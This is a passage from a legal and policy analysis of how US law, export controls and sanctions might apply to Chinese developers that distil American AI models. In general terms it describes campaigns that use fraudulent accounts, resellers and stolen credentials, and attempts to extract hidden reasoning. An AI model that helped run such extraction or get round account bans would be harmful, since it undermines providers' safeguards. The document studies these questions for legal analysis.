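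### Proving a trade-secret case

Even if a court accepted that hidden reasoning was a secret, the provider would have to connect it to a particular Chinese company, and would want to show that the company had trained on it. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains why this is harder than in an ordinary case. A competitor that receives a stolen customer list starts calling the customers, but a stolen training method leaves no such trace outside the company that uses it. Sometimes the product itself contains evidence of copying. Autodesk's suit against the software maker ZWCAD survived an early challenge because ZWCAD's products shared Autodesk's odd bugs. Kimi K3's tendency to identify itself as Claude is a similar but weaker sign.

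A defendant could also say that it used the American model's answers only to test its own model. Testing and training can look the same in the provider's logs. This defence matters less if the provider can prove that the answers contained secrets, because acquiring a secret by improper means breaks the law even if the defendant never uses it. But the defendant must have sought the secret. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over a job candidate who had allegedly revealed xAI's methods in a recruiting presentation. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* reports that the judge considered passive receipt insufficient. A company that sent millions of requests, or paid for transcripts as SenseTime allegedly did, would struggle to argue that it received secrets passively.

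Treating distillation as trade-secret theft would also create legal risk for people who took no part in it. The law covers anyone who acquires or uses a secret and has reason to know that someone else obtained it improperly. Many American start-ups build their products on open-weight Chinese models. If those models contained stolen secrets, the start-ups might be liable too, and the September advisory would make it harder for them to claim they didn't know. Tishler says it is unclear how the rule applies to a secret passed on in a model's parameters. Sokhansanj worries that a definition of theft written for Chinese companies would also be used in private lawsuits between American companies.

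In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove all this beyond reasonable doubt, as well as each defendant's knowledge and intent. For economic espionage, they would also have to prove that the defendant intended the offence to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would, but the September advisory alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns.

Prosecutors had a strong case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips, to a personal account while he pursued business plans in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to Toner, he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors could show the jury the files, Google's rules for protecting them and the account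 he copied them to. A distillation case would be weaker because the evidence would be the model's answers, which the provider itself sent to the defendant.

### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It forbids people from getting information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they are allowed. Offenders can get up to ten years in prison, and victims can sue.

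The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the act considerably. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate for money. He used his valid password to search a police database, though his department allowed such searches only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had broken the department's rule but not the act. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down": a person either may or may not enter a computer, or a particular part of it, and a bad motive makes no difference. If an employee may open Folder Y but not Folder X, taking a file from X is a crime under this part of the act, but taking one from Y is not, even for a forbidden purpose. Proskauer (2021) expected the ruling to affect disputes over scraping, and it applies just as directly to distillation. A customer who opens an honest account and trains a rival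 model on the answers is using permitted access for a forbidden purpose, like the employee who takes a file from Folder Y.

Most campaigns are less innocent than that, and the case against them depends on how they got in.

- **Using someone else's password or API key.** This is the clearest violation. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to extract protected records.
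- **Returning after a ban.** In 2016 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept entering Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop and blocked its network addresses. A campaign that replaces each closed account does much the same.
- **Opening an account under a false name.** This is uncertain if the provider has never banned the person behind it. The provider let the customer in, but only because the customer lied. *Van Buren* left open whether a gate has to be technical or whether a rule in a contract can be enough.
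- **Extracting hidden reasoning.** A prosecutor could compare the encrypted reasoning to Folder X. The defence would answer that the user typed a request into a service he was allowed to use, and the provider's own model wrote out the text.

Evidence of earlier bans could therefore be very valuable. CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge* recounts that in late 2024 Microsoft researchers reportedly detected unusual extraction from OpenAI developer accounts believed to belong to people linked to DeepSeek, and that OpenAI then blocked the accounts. If the same people came back under new names, they would struggle to claim they still had permission. Providers could cheaply strengthen future cases by sending each accused company a letter that explicitly withdraws permission to use their services in any way, including through resellers. They would still have to prove that the company was behind the next set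 of accounts.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, thinks campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the act. It is less confident that prosecution would achieve much, because the US government often can't reach defendants abroad, especially in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so prosecutors would have to wait for a defendant to travel. An indictment could still cause trouble for a senior AI researcher who attends foreign conferences.

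A provider that brings its own lawsuit can't recover much. It must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and investigating thousands of accounts would easily cost more than that. But the Supreme Court noted in *Van Buren* that the act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harm, such as damaged data. Anthropic could probably claim the cost of tracing and closing the accounts, but would find it much harder to claim the sales it lost to a cheaper Chinese model.

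### Wire fraud

Federal prosecutors may find that wire fraud fits the facts more easily. They have to prove that someone knowingly used a significant lie in a scheme to obtain money or property, and sent an electronic message across state or national borders to carry it out. They don't have to show that any information was secret or that anyone broke through a technical barrier. The maximum sentence is normally twenty years.

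The case is simple if the operator pays with stolen cards, because this takes money from the cardholder, the bank or the provider. It may also break laws on identity theft and card fraud. False names and locations are significant lies if the provider refuses to serve Chinese companies and would have rejected the application had it known the truth. A prosecutor would want records showing that the provider enforced that rule.

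The defence is strongest when an operator lies about its identity but pays full price with its own money. The Supreme Court held in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that wire fraud does not cover schemes that merely deprive someone of information useful for a business decision. The operator could argue that the provider received its usual fee and lost only the chance to choose its customers. But in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the court upheld fraud convictions over painting work on public projects in Philadelphia, which a contractor had won by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The court held that using a material lie to obtain money or property can be fraud even if the liar did not intend the victim to lose money.

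*Kousisis* leaves open whether model answers are property. There is a fairly good argument that they are, because a provider sells them at a published price and needs expensive computers to produce them. The argument is stronger for flat-rate subscriptions, where a campaign may use far more computing power than its fees cover. But the contractor in *Kousisis* received money, which is plainly property, and a court might see chatbot access as a service that falls outside the law.

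Only the government can prosecute wire fraud. A company can use it as the basis of a civil racketeering suit and claim triple damages, but it has to prove a pattern of crimes and an injury inside the United States. The government's more serious difficulty is identifying particular people who told the lies or knew about them. If a developer bought legitimate-looking access from a transfer station, the reseller may have told all the lies.

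### Copyright

Copyright law is a poor fit for distillation because it protects what a human author wrote, not how a program behaves. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning (2018)* points out that someone who rebuilds a model by querying it may write entirely different code that does the same job. The model's answers are also hard to claim, because American law requires a human author and no employee of Anthropic writes Claude's replies. If the answers contain any human authorship, it probably belongs to the campaign's engineers, who wrote the prompts. OpenAI's standard terms also assign to the customer whatever rights the company has in an answer.

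A recent appeals court ruling on training data does little to change this. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* describes a decision against a defunct legal research start-up that had used material from Westlaw, a legal database. Westlaw's summaries of court decisions can have copyright protection because human editors write them. The judges also stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

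The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. The encryption around OpenAI's hidden reasoning is a lock, and a provider's account checks may be one too. But the lock must protect a copyrighted work, and a model's reasoning has no more human authorship than its answers. A provider could instead argue that a banned user who gets back in has gained access to the model's software, which people wrote. The appeals court in California accepted a related argument in 2010, when the maker of the game *World of Warcraft* sued a company whose cheating software evaded its checks. However, players of the game see and hear art and sound that people created, while a distiller receives only text that probably has no owner.

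### Contract

A breach of contract is the easiest wrong to identify. In February, Anthropic complained that the three Chinese companies had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, as quoted by Fortune (2026). According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms prohibit using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's prohibit it without permission. Providers did not always have such specific clauses. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research (2020)* considered whether a court might extend the usual ban on reverse engineering "source code" to copying a model. By then, researchers had recreated small models hosted by Microsoft, Google and others with over 80 per cent accuracy, for less than $3.

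Courts might refuse to enforce the no-training clause. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions (2024)* argues that federal copyright law probably overrides it. The closest example is a lawsuit by Genius, a website that published song lyrics it did not own and prohibited visitors from copying them commercially. Genius sued Google for allegedly breaking that rule, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that Genius could not use a contract to create what amounted to a copyright. A model provider faces a similar objection if it tries to control text that it didn't write and doesn't own. Courts in other parts of the country have been more willing to enforce such terms, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A provider would therefore do well to also rely on its bans on false identities, reselling and use from China. Those clauses govern who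 may use the service, so copyright law is less likely to override them.

Some guidance may come from a suit that Fastcase, a legal research company, filed against its rival Alexi in November 2025. Fastcase sued over Alexi's use of licensed legal data for generative AI, and the outcome may depend on how the court reads terms such as "training" and "internal research", according to Proskauer. But Fastcase knew it was dealing with Alexi and had a licence agreement with it, whereas a model provider may have a contract only with a reseller in Singapore that used a false name. To hold the Chinese developer liable, the provider would have to prove that the reseller acted on the developer's behalf or that the developer deliberately caused the breach.

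Damages would be another problem. Courts usually try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. If Moonshot had obeyed Anthropic's terms, it would not have used Claude at all, and Anthropic would have earned less from the accounts. Anthropic's real loss is the business that Kimi may have taken from Claude. Lawyers quoted by the Hindustan Times think American companies could claim lost sales, but expect conclusive evidence to be hard to gather when the requests came through overseas middlemen. Anthropic would also have to separate the effect of distillation from that of Moonshot's own engineering and low prices.

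If the provider won, it would still have to collect the money. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments since 2017, but they can refuse on grounds of public interest, and the Chinese government has already called the accusations groundless. An arbitration award would be somewhat easier to enforce, since both countries have joined the main treaty on arbitration, but the developer may never have agreed to arbitrate. Alibaba sells cloud services in the United States, so it has assets there that a court could seize, but a start-up such as Moonshot may have very few.

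### Import bans

For manufactured goods, an American company can avoid having to collect damages by asking the US International Trade Commission to block imports made with stolen trade secrets. The company needs an established industry in the United States, but the theft can happen abroad. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking imports of Chinese railway wheels made with a process that the manufacturer had misappropriated in China.

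This works badly for AI models because the commission's power covers imported "articles". In 2015 the same appeals court held that articles are physical things, in a case about digital models of teeth sent over the internet from Pakistan. A Chinese model reaches American users as a download or as answers from a server, so customs officers have nothing to stop. The commission might be able to exclude a phone or robot with a distilled model installed, but the complainant would first have to prove a trade-secret violation or another unfair practice.

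### Why the courts have stayed out of it

Providers may have a case despite the lack of lawsuits. Litigation takes years, and lawyers told the Hindustan Times that it offers little benefit in such a fast-moving industry. A provider that sued would also have to reveal how it detects campaigns, and the defendant could demand records of the provider's own training, which might be embarrassing. Musk made his admission about xAI in a trial about something else, and Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes it as a reminder of why technology companies seldom sue each other.

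Arguing that distillation is illegal also conflicts somewhat with the companies' position in other courts. Authors and publishers have sued OpenAI and Anthropic for training on their work without permission, and the companies have answered that such training is lawful. If a provider called training on its model's answers "theft", the authors' lawyers would probably quote that against it. Claims about stolen cards and false identities avoid the contradiction because they concern how the distiller got access.

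Google has shown a more practical use of the courts. In June 2026 it sued a Chinese network that had used its Gemini model to defraud Americans, and asked for an order letting companies and law enforcement seize the network's web domains and freeze its accounts, according to The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network*. Although the case concerns ordinary scams, a provider could seek a similar order against a transfer station that uses American servers, domains or payment companies, and the court could grant it even if nobody from China appeared in court. The reseller would probably reopen elsewhere, and the developer would keep the answers it already had, but the order would interrupt a campaign sooner than a damages claim could.

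The Justice Department has so far brought cases that involve more tangible evidence. Besides Ding, it charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert AI servers to China in violation of export controls (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The best target for a first distillation case would probably be a reseller that used stolen cards or credentials and had some presence outside China. Prosecutors could charge it with wire fraud and computer fraud without having to persuade a jury that a chatbot's answers are a trade secret.

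| Legal theory | Conduct it could cover | Main obstacle | Who can bring the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Extracting hidden reasoning or secret training data | Providers sell ordinary answers to the public | The owner of the secret |
| Economic Espionage Act | The same conduct, with criminal intent | Proof of secrecy and knowledge; for espionage, also a benefit to a foreign government | Justice Department |
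| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Using stolen credentials, returning after a ban | Misusing an honest account is not enough | Justice Department; a provider with sufficient losses |
| Wire fraud | Using stolen cards, false names or false locations | Unclear whether answers are "property" if the operator paid for them | Justice Department |
| Copyright | Copying protected text or code | Model answers usually have no human author | The copyright owner |
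| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Bypassing encryption or account checks | A copyrighted work has to be behind the lock | Injured companies; Justice Department in wilful commercial cases |
| Contract | Training rival models, reselling access, use from China | Copyright law may override the no-training clause; damages are hard to prove and collect | The provider |
| International Trade Commission | Importing goods made with stolen secrets | Downloads and online services are not "articles" | A company with an established US industry |

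## The Entity List and other export controls

The government can punish a Chinese AI company without going to court by restricting what suppliers may send it, mainly through the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to export to a listed company, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. Just Security recommended first listing companies that run distillation campaigns, then sanctioning them if they continued. But the list only controls exports, and answers sent over the internet by an American model generally don't count as exports.

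### How BIS lists a company

The Entity List began in 1997 as a warning about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. A rule from BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing and gave listed companies an explicit right to ask for removal.

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Any member agency can propose a change at any time, so Defense could propose adding a Chinese developer over a distillation campaign. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, Commerce chairs the committee and a majority vote is enough to add a company. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president. A company may therefore stay off the list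 for diplomatic reasons however strong the evidence is, as DeepSeek has so far.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* says that to list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The facts don't have to prove a crime, or even that the company has already done anything wrong. Technical data that point to a developer's named employees, like the data Anthropic described in the DeepSeek case, would probably be enough. The committee can also use classified intelligence that the company never sees.

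BIS then publishes the listing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, normally without hearing from the company first. The entry lists the company's names and addresses, the items that need a licence and the policy for reviewing applications. For Chinese technology companies, BIS typically requires a licence for everything covered by the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, and reviews applications with a "presumption of denial". Suppliers can use the usual licence exemptions only if the entry allows it.

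Getting off the list is harder than getting onto it. A listed company can write to the committee's chair to request removal, and BIS may remove it if it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume. But the committee must agree unanimously, so one unconvinced agency can block a removal unless more senior officials overrule it. A developer would struggle to prove that it had stopped distilling, since campaigns are designed to look like the work of unrelated customers. American negotiators could offer removal in exchange for an end to distillation, but they would need every agency on the committee to accept the evidence, or the president to intervene.

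On the same evidence, BIS can also tell particular exporters by letter that they need a licence to send specified items to a company. The restriction binds only the exporters that receive the letter, but BIS can impose it without announcing a new listing. This would suit officials who wanted to stop one shipment during negotiations with Beijing, though it would do little to warn other developers.

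### Whether distillation is a ground for listing

BIS gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing: supporting terrorists, strengthening governments that sponsor terrorism, supplying conventional weapons in ways contrary to US interests, obstructing BIS inspections, and risking violations of the export rules. None of these resembles distillation, but BIS calls the examples illustrative, and the general standard gives the agencies wide discretion to decide what harms national security or foreign policy.

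BIS has used that discretion in a case about commercial copying. In October 2018 it listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company that was preparing to make memory chips. The American manufacturer Micron had accused Jinhua of using trade secrets stolen from Micron. BIS argued that Jinhua's production would probably rely on American technology and would threaten the survival of companies that supplied the US military. Officials could make a similar argument about distillation, because the military also buys American AI models and cheap imitations could reduce their developers' income. In 2024 a federal judge acquitted Jinhua of stealing trade secrets, but a listing does not require a conviction.

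The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export rules, also treats American leadership in science and technology as a requirement of national security. The Huizenga bill would declare distillation a threat to both national security and foreign policy interests, in nearly the same words as the listing standard. This would make a listing easier to defend, but BIS probably doesn't need it. Under the existing rules, the committee could reasonably list a company for a large, disguised campaign. Its case would be weaker against a developer that openly bought a modest number of answers and broke a no-training clause.

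Officials may prefer to list a company for a more familiar reason than distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reported that in March 2025 BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence for developing AI models and chips for military use. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot acquired restricted Nvidia servers, BIS could list it for evading export controls without mentioning distillation. That listing would be easier to defend, but it would mainly deter other developers from acquiring restricted chips rather than from distillation.

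### What a listing stops

The licence requirement applies when a listed company is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user in a transaction involving goods, software or technology that the export rules cover. "Technology" here means technical information, such as an unpublished chip design. The table shows how an ordinary listing affects the transactions that matter most to an AI developer.

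| Transaction with the listed company | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
| Selling it an American server or machine | Requires a licence |
| Sending it unpublished American software or designs | Requires a licence |
| Selling it a foreign-made chip | Requires a licence only if US export rules cover the chip |
| Giving it published research or open-source code | Generally no licence |
| Paying it for a service | Generally no licence |
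| Investing in it | No licence, though separate rules restrict some investment in Chinese AI |
| Downloading its open-weight models | Generally no licence |
| Renting it computing power abroad | Traditionally no licence; a November 2026 rule now covers large amounts |
| Selling it access to an American model | Generally no licence, with some doubt about certain answers |

A listing matters less for the most advanced AI chips than for somewhat weaker ones, because suppliers already need a licence to sell the most advanced chips to any company headquartered in China. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions under which BIS would license certain AI chips for China. The sale must not be prohibited by restrictions on particular users, and the Chinese buyer must keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A listing would therefore make it much harder for a developer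 to obtain such chips under those conditions, or to rent them from a Chinese company that had.

American companies often do less business with a listed company than the law allows. The Straits Times notes that BIS advises treating transactions "of any nature" with a listed company as carrying a red flag. A cautious bank or cloud platform may close the company's account. Just Security expects that listing the large Chinese AI developers would also oblige American cloud providers, routing services and model platforms to check their customers much more carefully. A developer that sells services abroad, as Alibaba does, has more to lose from such caution than one that works mostly in China.

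### Why remote access is often not an export

Exporting usually means sending something out of the country, but a computer rented over the internet stays where it is. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

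Much the same reasoning applies to a model. If an engineer in Beijing asks Claude a question, the model's parameters remain on the server and only the answer crosses the border. The export rules would not normally cover an essay or a solution to a maths problem. But a new program is software, and an unpublished explanation of how to manufacture a machine part could count as technology, so sending either to a listed company might require a licence. BIS's advice about rented computers does not settle the question, and the bureau does not appear to have ruled on it.

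BIS could issue guidance that a model provider needs a licence to supply such answers to a listed developer. American providers already refuse to serve these companies, so the guidance would mainly affect cloud platforms and routing services that don't vet their customers closely. It would not help a provider recognise a campaign run through a transfer station under a false name.

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 export law to the use of controlled technology over a network. Its supporters mostly worry about Chinese companies renting advanced chips through the cloud. WilmerHale notes that the bill has some support in both parties. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

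Even if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would probably need another rule before it could use the new power against distillation. BIS would have to decide that sending prompts to a closed model counts as remotely accessing a controlled item, and it currently has no category for such models. The Biden administration created one for the parameters of advanced models in January 2025, but BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

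### Z.AI as a test case

Z.AI, also called Zhipu, is the best available test of how listing affects a company that distils. BIS listed it in January 2025, saying that its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. The campaigns that the NSA, CISA, the FBI and Anthropic attributed to it were still going on in mid-2026.

Z.AI also kept growing. It floated on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which being on the Entity List does not prevent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that on 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It was also working on the much larger GLM-5.5, which a source expected the new limits on overseas computing to delay. If the source was right, Z.AI was probably still counting on rented American chips 22 months after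 BIS had added it to the Entity List.

An ordinary listing therefore does not cut a developer off from American models' answers, as the law would suggest, since the answers usually aren't exports. The same source attributed part of GLM-5.5's delay to American providers improving their safeguards against distillation, which suggests that providers can restrict access to those answers more directly than BIS can.

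The case is much less informative about deterrence. BIS listed Z.AI for military work, so the company had no reason to think that giving up distillation would get it off the list. A developer that faced listing specifically for distillation, and could avoid it by stopping, might behave differently. It is also unknown how Z.AI would have done without the restrictions. It might have bought more hardware and built better models.

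The published counts give little support to the plausible argument that listing Z.AI made matters worse, because a developer with fewer chips has more reason to copy a competitor's work. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba and Moonshot, which BIS had not listed, than to Z.AI, so a developer evidently doesn't need to be listed to find American models' answers worth collecting.

### Footnote 4 and the Megaspeed listing

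The scope of a listing also depends on where the company's hardware comes from. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Under "foreign direct product" rules, US export controls cover some goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that uses American machines may therefore need permission from the US government to sell a chip to a third country.

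One of these rules applies to advanced AI chips worldwide, whoever buys them. Another covers a wider range of products, but only when they are for companies that BIS has marked with "Footnote 4" on the Entity List. A supplier may need a licence to sell an ordinary foreign-made networking chip to a Footnote 4 company, even though it could sell the same chip to another listed company without one.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and six related companies to the Entity List without Footnote 4. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg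 figures in The Straits Times. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

BIS had previously used Footnote 4 for Chinese companies it listed over access to AI chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that the omission meant the listing had essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors, because most of them come from Taiwan. He thought the omission could be a mistake or a deliberate attempt to limit the restrictions.

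Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagreed. The separate worldwide rule already puts advanced Nvidia and AMD chips under US control, and BIS kept that scope in November. Since a listing covers every item that the export rules cover, suppliers still need a licence to sell those chips to Megaspeed. New controls on Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand would have required one anyway, but the listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse.

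Tom's Hardware's interpretation is more convincing for advanced chips. McGuire's objection still holds for weaker foreign-made AI chips, networking chips and other equipment, some of which Megaspeed may be able to buy without a licence. The same gap would matter if BIS listed Moonshot or DeepSeek, because a large AI cluster needs a lot of equipment besides its main processors. A Footnote 4 designation would let BIS restrict much more of that equipment, but not what Chinese suppliers sell if they use no relevant American technology.

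A listing can also influence other governments. The day after the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise the country's data centres against providing space or services to the seven companies. US export law would not necessarily have required the data centres to refuse them. The ministry's advice may hurt Megaspeed more than the licence requirement, because the company needs somewhere to run the chips it already owns.

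### The 50 per cent rule

Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, one of the companies listed with Megaspeed. BIS listed Apex for its links to Megaspeed, not for distillation, and the listing does not cover Alibaba. Listing a parent company does not automatically cover its subsidiaries either. A listed developer can therefore set up a separate company under another name, and suppliers may deal with the new company until BIS lists it too, as long as they don't knowingly help the parent evade the restrictions.

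BIS (2025) tried to close this gap with the "affiliates rule", published on 30 September 2025. The rule would extend the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which it owns at least 50 per cent. Stakes held by different listed companies would be added together. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a start-up and another owned 20 per cent, the rule would cover the start-up and any foreign company that the start-up owned.

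The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a listed developer that owned 49 per cent of a company and appointed most of its board would not trigger it. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* adds that US companies are exempt even if a listed company owns them outright. The rule would also do little about transfer stations, since developers generally buy from independent resellers. It would be more useful against a subsidiary that a listed developer set up in Singapore to obtain servers.

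The rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Just before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the requirements will return unchanged after that date.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to the suspension in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. The rule's future therefore depends largely on the trade talks. For now, a listing covers a developer's subsidiary only if BIS names it.

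### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies have been able to rent, in other countries, advanced American chips that they could not buy for use at home. BIS restricted this on 19 November through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to BIS's press release (2026). The restrictions cover companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered, in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. They apply whether or not a company has distilled an American model.

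A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to these companies. BIS measures the amount in "total processing performance" (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, it multiplies the number of basic operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

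1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, so a data centre crosses it by providing these customers with 758 H100s. With Nvidia's newer B300, it takes only 223 chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Both numbers are far below the tens of thousands of chips that a company may need to train a leading model.

A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 200 B300s in each of many data centres, but BIS counts linked data centres together, even if the link is only digital. Unlinked clusters are poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. They would be more useful for answering customers' questions or generating practice material, which each cluster can do alone.

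The data centre may need a licence too. If it bought its chips for permitted customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if someone else imported the chips. Suppliers have to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't explain, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

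BIS will review applications case by case, not with a presumption of denial. It exempts data centres that provide the computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Several deadlines follow:

- **21 December 2026:** Suppliers have until this date to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).
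- **19 January 2027:** The public comment period ends.
- **17 February 2027:** Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies must have a licence to continue, Lin reports from BIS guidance of 1 December. Those without one face future export restrictions.

BIS also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. American-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, so a supplier would need a licence to sell them to a Malaysian hospital for its own research.

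The most contentious part is BIS's position that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had understood such rentals to be legal. BIS wants violators to report themselves. An operator that applies for a licence to continue such a rental may have to reveal that it broke the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it.

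BIS's authority to regulate remote access in this way is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to exported chips, which its powers have long covered. That argument is strongest when BIS attaches a condition to a new sale, and weaker when it demands a licence from a foreign operator that already owns the chips and is only changing customers. The rule's text does not cover chips in American data centres, because no one has exported them, so on paper a Chinese company could still rent them.

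BIS could also use the Entity List against the data centres. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that a foreign company could be listed for training AI models for Chinese companies if those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A listing would hurt a Malaysian data centre that depends on future Nvidia deliveries more than a Beijing developer that is already turning to Huawei's chips.

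The computing restrictions affect Chinese developers more than an ordinary listing does, because they limit access to computing power that large models need and domestic suppliers can't yet fully replace. But they are badly targeted as a response to distillation. A Chinese developer that has never used an American model faces the same limits as Alibaba, and one that gives up distillation gains nothing. BIS could change that in its case-by-case reviews by treating data centres more favourably if their Chinese customers end their distillation campaigns and allow some way of checking, but it has not announced such a policy.

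## Sanctions and transaction bans under emergency powers

Export controls limit what a Chinese developer can buy, and sanctions can also stop it from selling to Americans, using American banks and raising American money. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), but by early December the Treasury had not imposed sanctions for distillation on any of the six companies in the September advisory. The Treasury could use either of two existing sets of criteria to impose them, or the president could write a third. All three options for freezing a company's assets depend on a 1977 statute that exempts information from its bans, and it is unclear how far that exemption covers an AI model that anyone can download.

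### How IEEPA works

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In practice, this threshold is low. Dozens of these emergencies are still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and presidents renew them every year by issuing a short notice. Congress can end one by joint resolution, but in practice it needs enough votes to override a veto.

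An executive order then sets out what conduct can lead to sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) gathers evidence that a company meets the criteria, consults other departments and publishes the company's name. It normally gives no warning, because a warning would give the company time to move its money. From then on, anyone in the United States who holds the company's property must freeze it. The company still owns the property but can't spend, sell or move it. US persons, who include American companies and their foreign branches, may not deal with the company.

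The ban covers funds, goods and services that Americans provide to a blocked party or receive from it, according to a Treasury release reposted by Compliance Alliance. OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own at least half of it, even if OFAC hasn't named it. BIS has suspended its similar rule for the Entity List, so for now a blocking order would cover far more of a developer's subsidiaries than a listing would.

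The U.S. Treasury warns that OFAC can impose civil penalties on a "strict liability" basis, so an American company can be fined for a payment it did not know was illegal. The maximum fine per violation is more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

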